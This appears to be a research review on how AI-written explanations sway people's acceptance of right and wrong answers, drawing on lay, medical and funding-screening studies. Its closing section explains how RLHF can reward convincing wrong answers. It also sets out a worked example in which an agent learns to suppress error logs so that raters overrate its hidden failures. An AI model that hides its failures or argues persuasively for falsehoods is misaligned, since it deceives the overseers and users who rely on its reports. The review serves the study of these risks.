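Researchers can compare honest and false explanations of the same claim by choosing which side the model takes. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true) and could change each rating after seeing feedback from an AI. Some saw only a label of true or false, and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the explanations by completing a sentence such as "This is false because". The researchers then selected relevant explanations and checked their facts and logic.

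A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. This is good evidence that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, because the comparison group saw equally wrong labels without explanations.

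Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial beliefs. Someone who already leans towards the right answer has more room to change their belief when the AI argues for the wrong one.

Participants' belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after logically invalid deceptive explanations, whose reasons would not have supported the verdict even if true, than after logically valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Participants who thought they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Scores on a test of people's tendency to question their first answer did not predict who would resist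 deceptive explanations.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning, some with deliberately introduced flaws. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on whether its reasoning was sound, and participants who trusted the model more noticed fewer errors. Trust may have made them less careful, but missing errors may also have led them to trust the model more.

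In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. GPT-4o always gave correct advice, but for one group the researchers had it justify that advice with features of a different style. While they had the AI's help, people scored 92.5% with correct explanations, 87.9% with advice alone and 86.0% with incorrect explanations. People without AI scored 60.8%.

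The advice was always right, so people in the advised groups made errors only when they rejected it. They rejected it for 14% of buildings when the explanation was incorrect and 7.5% when it was correct, so they evidently paid some attention to the explanations. However, incorrect explanations did not reliably lead to more errors than no explanation.

Participants then classified more buildings on their own. Those who had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, compared with 65.4% after advice alone and 72.5% after correct explanations. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair later unaided work, but their direct tests do not support this. The gap with advice alone is only 2.1 points, and the gap with correct explanations could be chance (p = 0.085). People who had seen incorrect explanations were worse at describing the styles, scoring 54.6% on a test of this,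 compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only advice (p = 0.046). They had apparently learned some false reasons but still recognised the buildings about as well as the advice-only group.

### Conversation and feedback

Chatbot users, unlike readers of a written explanation, can ask for clarification or raise an objection. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on such exchanges. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

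The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the clearest test of whether people learn from an advisor's record. It compared advisors that had been right in all four earlier conversations with advisors that had been wrong in all four. The fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so both kinds of advisor now argued for a wrong answer.

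Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, the advisor that had always been right persuaded 67% to switch to the wrong answer, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the advisor that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35), so participants without feedback did not detectably adjust to the advisor's record in either direction.

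Feedback protected people from the bad advisor but made them more vulnerable to the good advisor's mistakes. After seeing four pieces of good advice confirmed, two-thirds gave up an answer they had been almost certain was right. Reviewers are in a similar position when a generally accurate AI makes a mistake.

People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had little confidence about. Without feedback, the advisor changed the minds of about 90% of participants, regardless of how often it had been right. With feedback, it persuaded 95% if it had always been right and 80% if it had been right half the time. If it had always been wrong, it still persuaded 61%, even though participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

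For half the participants in the third experiment, the advisor only stated an answer, which makes this the closest match to a prediction-only condition. These static hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback had an effect on hints similar to its effect on conversations. When people received feedback, hints persuaded 25% of them if earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from a source's record without building rapport with it.

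The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and all participants received feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

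The human advisors were other participants, not experts, and had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their poor explanations may have kept them from getting credit for being right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people would weigh AI advice against a specialist's.

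Jones and colleagues also examined all 3,563 conversations. When the AI flattered people in its first message, they were more likely to end up agreeing with it, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

### Whether true answers are more persuasive

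Jones and colleagues tested whether AI can argue much better for true answers than for false ones, which would make its persuasiveness less of a concern. They pooled conversations in which the truth of the model's answer did not depend on its record. When the model disagreed with participants, it persuaded 81% of them if it was arguing for a true answer and 71% if it was arguing for a false one.

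The advantage was about 1 point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of it arose because people who were confident and right became harder to mislead. Confidence was a poor guide to being right, however, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Some of the advantage may also have come from the model conceding, which it did in 8% of conversations when told to defend a wrong answer but only once in 1,467 when defending a right one. Without these concessions, the overall advantage falls just short of significance (p = 0.053), although the link with confidence remains. Concessions do not explain the results for GPT-5, which never conceded. On the last question of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 78% of people when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for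 a falsehood (p = 0.06), compared with 65% and 33% for human advisors. The gap looks larger for the human advisors, but the difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. But arguments against the conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments in favour.

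### Acceptance bias or lost discrimination

The table compares the experiments that give acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers. Each arrow runs from the comparison condition to the condition with more explanation. The figures for Jones and colleagues are from participants in the third experiment who received no feedback and disagreed with the advisor, and cover only the first four questions.

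| Comparison | Origin of the wrong answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: no AI → explained verdict | Model's own mistakes | 61% → 87% | 51% → 65% | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| Palod and colleagues: solution → one-sided argument | Model's own mistakes | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% | 0.16 → 0.44 |
| Palod and colleagues: solution → reasoning trace | Model's own mistakes | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% | 0.16 → 0.57 |
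| Jones and colleagues: static hint → conversation | Assigned by researchers | 25% → 81% | 32% → 48% | −0.21 → 0.93 |
| Lukassen and colleagues: forecast → explained forecast (AI judges) | Corrupted input data | 95% → 98% | 70% → 85% | 1.12 → 1.08 |

In every comparison with human participants, acceptance of right answers rose by more than acceptance of wrong ones, so discrimination improved. This is evidence against the idea that fluent explanations generally make people worse judges of AI answers, but it is not strong evidence that they make people better judges, because the groups in the first three rows were small and the comparison by Jones and colleagues was exploratory. In that comparison, the advisors defending right answers had also been right throughout. In the first conversation, before they had any record, the advisors defending right answers persuaded 65% of people, and those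 defending wrong answers persuaded 59%.

When people know little about a question, conversation with the model may do nothing to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On the low-confidence questions in the first experiment, the model persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

Among experiments with natural mistakes, only the exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). Steyvers and colleagues' finding on length looks more like acceptance bias, since confidence rose but discrimination did not improve, though they measured confidence and not decisions to accept. Among experiments with assigned answers, Danry and colleagues show that false explanations strengthen belief in wrong labels, but telling the two patterns apart also requires knowing how much honest explanations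 strengthen belief in right labels. Spitzer and colleagues cannot distinguish the two patterns because their AI never gave a wrong answer.

The largest effects, such as two-thirds of people giving up a correct answer, come from experiments in which researchers told the model to argue for a falsehood. Unprompted mistakes could be easier to catch, because a model that hasn't been told to persuade may express doubt or show its faulty working. They could also be harder to catch, because the model may be unable to produce a better answer when challenged. The model that Jones and colleagues used could usually have answered correctly if asked, and it sometimes abandoned the wrong answer when challenged.

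## Studies in medicine and in the screening of proposals

Most people in the experiments so far were online workers or students answering questions outside their own line of work. Doctors might be harder to mislead, because they have years of training to judge the reasons given for a diagnosis, and a patient's health may depend on their decision. Researchers have tested this with doctors and with people who screen funding applications, and their results conflict.

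### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both lay people and doctors in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The published figures given in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those in the preprint.

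The 623 lay participants looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed an ordinary mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They had first read a guide to warning signs such as irregular borders. Each person judged 12 images, which the researchers had chosen so that their classifier was right on exactly ten. Without help, people scored 69.7%.

All participants saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence, and the prediction-only group saw nothing more. The other groups also saw a heat map, three similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the explanations but did not make the diagnoses. The researchers gave it the classifier's label, whether or not it was correct, and asked for short bullet points that justified the label and listed only criteria it was certain of. Xu's team acknowledges that this prompt may have made the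 explanations sound more confident.

The table shows how much each kind of advice changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI. The last column is for the physicians, who did a different task.

| Shown with the diagnosis | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Lay people, overall | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
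| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Lay people gained most from written explanations when the AI was right and lost most when it was wrong. Neither difference from the prediction-only group is reliable by itself (p = 0.18 when the AI was right, 0.11 when it was wrong). But the gap between the two kinds of case was 11.3 points wider with the written explanation, which would seldom happen by chance (p = 0.032). This is fairly good evidence that the text made people follow the AI more, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

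Under the assumptions below, signal detection theory suggests that the written explanations only made people readier to accept any diagnosis, right or wrong. Suppose that unaided people would score 69.7% both on the images the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. They would then accept about 78% of right diagnoses and 45% of wrong ones with the prediction alone, and 83% and 51% with the written explanation. Discrimination (d'), which measures how well people tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, is about 0.9 in both cases. It also stays about the same across the two cases if the AI's mistakes fall on images that people find harder.

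In one of the cases that misled people, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation mentioned that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented features but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader who has just learned the warning signs can easily see an irregular border once the text mentions one.

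Three dermatologists also rated the explanations. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from text than from heat maps and about 9 points more than from similar images, apparently because the text was more persuasive. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

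### When the explanation pays off

Whether the explanation raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be that share, and assume that the effects in the table hold at any level of accuracy. The written explanation then beats the prediction alone when

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p)

The explanation adds 4.8 points on cases the AI gets right and subtracts 6.5 points on cases it gets wrong, so it gives a net gain only if 4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. p must therefore be above about 0.58.

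However, an AI that is right only 58% of the time would lower average accuracy whether it gave a written explanation or only a prediction. On the same figures, advice with a written explanation is better than no AI only when the AI is right more than 61% of the time, and a prediction alone is better only above 63%. So whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth consulting, including the explanation gives higher average accuracy.

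Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. At the classifier's accuracy in this experiment, the explanation would add about four correct decisions per 100 images on cases the AI got right and lose about one on cases it got wrong. This is a net benefit unless following a wrong diagnosis does nearly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With skin cancer, it may well do more harm than that. Someone who believes a wrong diagnosis of "ordinary mole" may put off treatment, while someone who rejects a correct one will probably just see a doctor.

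AI advice also helped less with detecting cancer than the overall gain suggests, because it mostly reduced false alarms. Across all groups, it raised accuracy by 11.1 points on ordinary moles but by only 0.5 on melanomas, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The 58% threshold is a rough guide because it is based on uncertain differences. People might also grow warier of an AI that made more mistakes, and a weaker classifier would get different images wrong, perhaps ones that people find easy.

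### Physicians naming skin diseases

The 153 primary care physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues had a much harder task. They saw 12 images with no patient history and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most cases were one of four conditions: eczema, pityriasis rosea (a common rash), Lyme disease or skin lymphoma. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without the AI's help, the physicians put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases.

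AI advice raised this figure by 21.5 points, to about 33%. The physicians were still far less accurate than the AI, so they must have failed to rank many of its correct diagnoses first. Nearly 60% of their answers had the right disease among the three, which suggests that they often added the AI's diagnosis below their own.

The kinds of advice rank in opposite order for physicians and lay people. Physicians did best with the bare prediction and worst with the written explanation, but the 8-point difference could be chance, so it is weak evidence that explanations worsen physicians' performance. Written explanations did help physicians judge how sure to be. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 when they worked alone and 0.49 with written explanations.

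When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, regardless of what accompanied the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) quotes Xu's explanation that experts can check an argument against what they already know, while less experienced people treat the argument as part of the evidence.

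This result is poor evidence for that, though it may be true, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few correct answers to lose. Lay people with written explanations lost about 30% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and the same proportion would lower the physicians' accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

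The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out harm. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had written explanations did 2.8 points better than those who had only the prediction (95% confidence interval, 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better). That range includes the 6.5-point loss among lay people.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because the students did the same task as the physicians. Xu's team called participants deferential if they answered correctly only on cases the AI got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease. Both differences are statistically significant.

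However, this definition partly measures skill. The task was so hard that someone who ignored the AI would probably still fail the two or three cases it got wrong, and so count as deferential. This also affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate without help (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest), because more skilled people were more likely to get at least one of those cases right and avoid the label.

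### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also randomised when participants saw the AI's answer. Some gave their own answer first, then revised it after seeing the AI's. Others saw the AI's answer together with the image, then reconsidered with the advice hidden.

Lay people and physicians each had about the same final accuracy whether or not the AI came first. The share who deferred to the AI appeared to rise when it came first, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes the effect in clinicians as noticeable, but the preprint found no significant difference in either population. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people.

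The case for having doctors commit to a diagnosis first therefore needs support from other experiments that test it. Committing first may also make diagnostic suggestions less useful. The radiology study described next cites research in which such suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a view, but helped little afterwards.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable medical result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or two scans, giving 2,020 assessments in total. They typed in their answers, as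 in the task for physicians.

One group worked without AI. The other three each received GPT-4's diagnoses in a different format. The standard format gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The second listed five possible diagnoses from most to least likely, with a short comment on each. The third showed step by step how the evidence led to one diagnosis. The researchers left all of GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

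The ranges in the table show how the rates varied with whether the explanation for a diagnosis was itself correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on the list.

| Format of advice | AI right | Gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 13 of 20 | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
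| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard format. Neither of the other two formats reliably improved accuracy over having no AI. The step-by-step reasoning was about 190 words long, three times the length of the standard advice, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with either. This suggests that longer arguments don't always make errors more convincing.

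The 30% figure comes from 23 radiologists judging the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong, and the difference between the two formats has a margin of sampling error of at least 12 points either way. The standard format often included a few sentences about the findings, so the experiment compares long explanations with short ones more than it compares explanations with none.

The AI's own accuracy is a more serious complication. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer as well as its explanation, and GPT-4 got one more case right when asked to do so than it did in the standard format. If every radiologist given the wrong advice missed that case, and nine in ten of those given the right advice followed it, that case alone would account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

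Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. One analysis adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard format, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. The adjustment did not account for how convincing each mistake was, and the formats did not all fail on the same cases.

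The other analysis kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the standard format, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The researchers point out that this analysis leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference. But in those cases the quality of the advice also varied with the format, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the explanation from that of a better diagnosis.

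They believe that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors. The rates in the table give little support for this. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists caught no more wrong diagnoses than with the standard format, but they followed more of the right ones. When a correct diagnosis came with faulty reasoning, they followed it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. Radiologists who were checking the steps closely should have hesitated more over the faulty ones. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so agreeing with it more often would have raised accuracy even if radiologists were no better at spotting errors.

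The ranked list led radiologists to settle too early on one diagnosis, which doctors learn to avoid by considering several. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists still gave the first diagnosis in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else. That would explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were absent from the list, but not why they passed over the correct one in second place. They may have favored the first diagnosis because it was ranked highest.

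### Text and heat maps for clinicians

A third experiment with medical staff agrees better with the results from lay people. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues compared written and visual explanations by having 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map to the text reduced it, perhaps because the map showed readers where on the X-ray to check the claim.

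The study also found that an explanation's usefulness depended on whether its accuracy matched that of the advice. Obviously wrong reasons give the reader a sign that a diagnosis is wrong, but factually sound ones, such as a correct observation that a mole is asymmetrical, do not.

Heat maps alone offer little protection against wrong AI answers, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They asked 457 hospital clinicians to decide whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

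Clinicians scored 73.0% without AI. Advice from an unbiased model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Advice from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps should have exposed the bias by showing that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the 2.3-point improvement over biased advice alone could easily be chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Most of the harm came from the wrong prediction, and the heat maps did not detectably increase or reduce it.

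Dermatologists have done somewhat better with explanations designed for their own specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), the accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. The same people took part in both phases, so practice may account for some of the gain. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI, which would be a benefit only if the AI were reliable enough to justify it.

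### Screening proposals for funding

These medical experiments all used test cases, but Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied people doing real work. They worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. For its 2024 challenge on health equity, 156 community screeners and 72 experts decided which of 48 proposals should advance to the next round.

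GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and named the criteria behind each failure. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, and with its recommendations and a written rationale.

Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI recommendations, with or without rationales. Rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or failing it on objective criteria, which are matters of fact. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, which require judgment, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and community screeners responded similarly.

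This pattern is plausible, because a screener can check a factual criterion against the application. It is harder to check whether an idea is novel enough, so an articulate opinion has more influence. Mouse-tracking data fit this account. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, especially if it came with a rationale. However, the researchers did not assign screeners to click more, and those who already disagreed with the advice may have looked harder for reasons to override it.

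A 12-point rise in agreement would indicate over-reliance only if some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A biopsy can settle whether a mole is cancerous, but no comparable test exists for a proposal. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of creative work is often hard to judge even after someone has implemented the idea. *The Future of Decision-Making*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the 2024 paper, calls the version with rationales particularly effective, citing the fact that screeners followed it more, but they would also have followed it more if the rationales had led them to make bad decisions.

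A 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, added a comparison of the screeners' decisions with in-depth expert evaluations and reached a less favourable conclusion. By that standard, both forms of AI help led to better decisions than screening without AI. Rationales made screeners comply with the AI more but did not improve their decisions further, and may have led them to reject more of the promising proposals.

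This benchmark counts a recommendation as wrong when the expert evaluators disagree with it. This is a reasonable standard for a funder that wants its first round to predict the decisions of its later ones. But experts disagree with one another, so some of the AI's "errors" will be matters of taste. Experts and the AI may also share a preference, such as for polished writing, and if this led both to reject a good proposal, the benchmark would count the rejection as correct. The funder is unlikely to find out, because it never sees what a rejected proposal could have achieved.

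### Why the results differ

Xu's team favours expertise as the explanation, and the comparison between physicians and medical students gives this view some support. But qualifications alone do not protect people. Written explanations led healthcare practitioners to over-rely on AI when reading chest X-rays, and at MIT Solve they swayed experts as much as everyone else.

The word "expert" also means different things in these studies. At MIT Solve it covered the programme's staff, sponsors and reviewers. The primary care physicians were qualified doctors but could rarely name the skin diseases they saw. The relevant difference is probably whether a person could have solved the case alone. That would fit the hypothesis of Vaccaro and colleagues that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. A direct test would measure each person's unaided accuracy on one set of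 cases and their response to wrong advice on another.

The 30% rate among radiologists and the rate of about 50% implied for lay people cannot be compared directly, because the tasks differ in ways that affect the figures regardless of the participants' expertise. When there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, but a doctor making an open-ended diagnosis can reject the AI's mistake and still be wrong. Two people are also less likely to name the same wrong disease by chance than to pick the same wrong option out of two.

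The source of the explanation may also matter. In the skin study, one model made the diagnosis and another had to defend it, listing only points it was certain of, which was likely to produce a one-sided case. In the radiology study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis by working through the patient's history and scans. The radiologists had the same material and could check each step against it, although their willingness to follow diagnoses with faulty reasoning suggests that they often didn't. No study has given the same doctors both kinds of explanation for the same errors, so this remains a conjecture.

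The AI's accuracy relative to the person explains much of the variation in overall results. The AI outperformed the lay people, the primary care physicians and the radiologists, so each group gained on average from agreeing with it more. Relative accuracy explains less about how people responded when the AI was wrong. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses far more often in the ranked list than in either other format, even though its first diagnosis was wrong most often in the list. In the reported data, they received no feedback on which format to trust less, and the list gave them little reason to doubt its first entry.

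## Why training on human approval can reward convincing errors

The experiments described so far did not examine how training shapes an AI's explanations. RLHF rewards language models for answers that people approve of. If raters accept wrong answers more readily when the explanations sound good, training could make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

### Correctness, approval and the proxy

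Wen and colleagues make this argument by distinguishing three quantities. Developers want true correctness, such as a program that works, but establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. In practice, developers can collect human approval, which consists of the verdicts of individual people who have limited time, take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. The trained proxy, usually a reward model, predicts that approval, and RLHF trains the AI to increase the proxy's score.

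Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions. Some of its wrong answers are convincing, and the others are plain, meaning that raters usually notice their faults. Raters approve 80% of right answers, 70% of convincing wrong ones and 30% of plain wrong ones, and the reward model predicts these rates accurately. The table shows two ways training could raise the model's score.

| | Before training | After learning to argue better | After learning to answer better |
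|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Convincing wrong answers | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Plain wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| All answers approved | 59 | 71 | 74 |
| Wrong answers approved | 19 | 31 | 10 |
| Wrong-answer acceptance rate | 38% | 62% | 50% |

A model that learns to argue better gains 12 points of approval without getting any more questions right. A developer who tracked only approval would think it had improved.

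RLHF treats points earned by being right the same as points earned by sounding right. Right answers score slightly higher in the example, but training can only reinforce what the model produces. A model that cannot solve the hard questions will rarely produce right answers to reinforce, but it may quite often produce a confident tone or a selective quotation by chance.

The argument therefore holds only if raters miss some errors, particularly well-argued ones, and the model can produce a convincing error more easily than a right answer. It fails when being right is the easiest way to get approval, which is likely when the model can already solve a type of problem some of the time, or when mistakes are easy to spot, as in a completed sudoku. A more capable model can solve more problems, which weakens the argument for any given task, but people also give capable models harder tasks, on which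 they miss more errors.

For training to reward convincing errors, the reward model must also share people's weaknesses. The model is trained on the reward model's scores rather than people's reactions, so it may learn tricks that raise its score without convincing people. Wen and colleagues cite a program trained to write summaries that scored well on an automatic measure. Its summaries were barely readable, so nobody would have approved them. A reward model trained on people's ratings is more likely to make the mistakes people make. Wen and colleagues use the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model trained this way becomes better at convincing people of wrong answers without its developers intending it.

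This is hard to measure because the acceptance rate for wrong answers can rise when the model has only become more accurate. In the last column of the table, it rises from 38% to 50% because training removed plain errors and left the convincing ones. A fair test has to compare questions the model gets wrong both before and after training.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the argument for raters who cannot see everything the AI did. This is common with AI agents, which run commands and visit websites out of the user's sight.

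The raters in this model are close to ideal, except that they see only part of what happened. They know what they want, form a belief about what probably happened from what they can see, and tend to prefer the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it selects the behaviour with the highest value as raters perceive it (J_obs) rather than the highest true value (J).

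Raters overestimate some courses of events and underestimate others. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate a given behaviour, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures, both in comparison with the behaviour that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the AI's behaviour looks better to raters (higher J_obs), and they overestimate it more (higher E⁺).
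- Overjustification: raters underestimate the AI's behaviour less (lower E⁻), but its true value is lower (lower J). Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing past work, leaving no time to plan.

They prove that if RLHF selects a behaviour other than the truly best one, that behaviour must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The selected behaviour looks better than the best one but is worth less, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation above, its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. The definition of deceptive inflation does not require the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

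In the simplest example, an AI installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The AI can install CUDA openly, so that the log shows success or failure, or add a command that suppresses error messages. The AI earns 1 point for installing the driver and 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

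An attempt with errors visible is worth 11 points if it succeeds and −4 if it fails. Half of attempts fail, so the average is 3.5. With errors suppressed, the values are 11 and −5, an average of 3, so the AI should leave errors visible. But a hidden failure produces a log that shows only the driver, just as if the AI had stopped after installing it, which would be worth 1 point. A rater who considers the two explanations equally likely values this log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. Suppressing errors then appears to the rater to be worth 4.5 on average (halfway between 11 and −2), more than the 3.5 for leaving them visible, so RLHF teaches the AI to hide its errors. The rater overvalues each hidden failure by 3 points, which makes the average overestimate across all attempts, E⁺, 1.5.

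Moderate suspicion is not enough to prevent this. A rater who sees no error in the log but is 80% sure that the attempt failed still values it at −3.8, slightly above the −4 for a visible failure. RLHF favours the attempt that leaves errors visible only if the rater's suspicion exceeds five-sixths, or about 83%.

Strong suspicion can cause overjustification instead. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the AI should stop after installing the driver and collect 1 point. But if a rater sees no CUDA output in the log and is 90% sure that the AI is concealing it, the rater values that log at −4.4 points. RLHF then selects an open attempt, worth −2.5 points on average, because even when it fails, the rater can see that the AI is hiding nothing.

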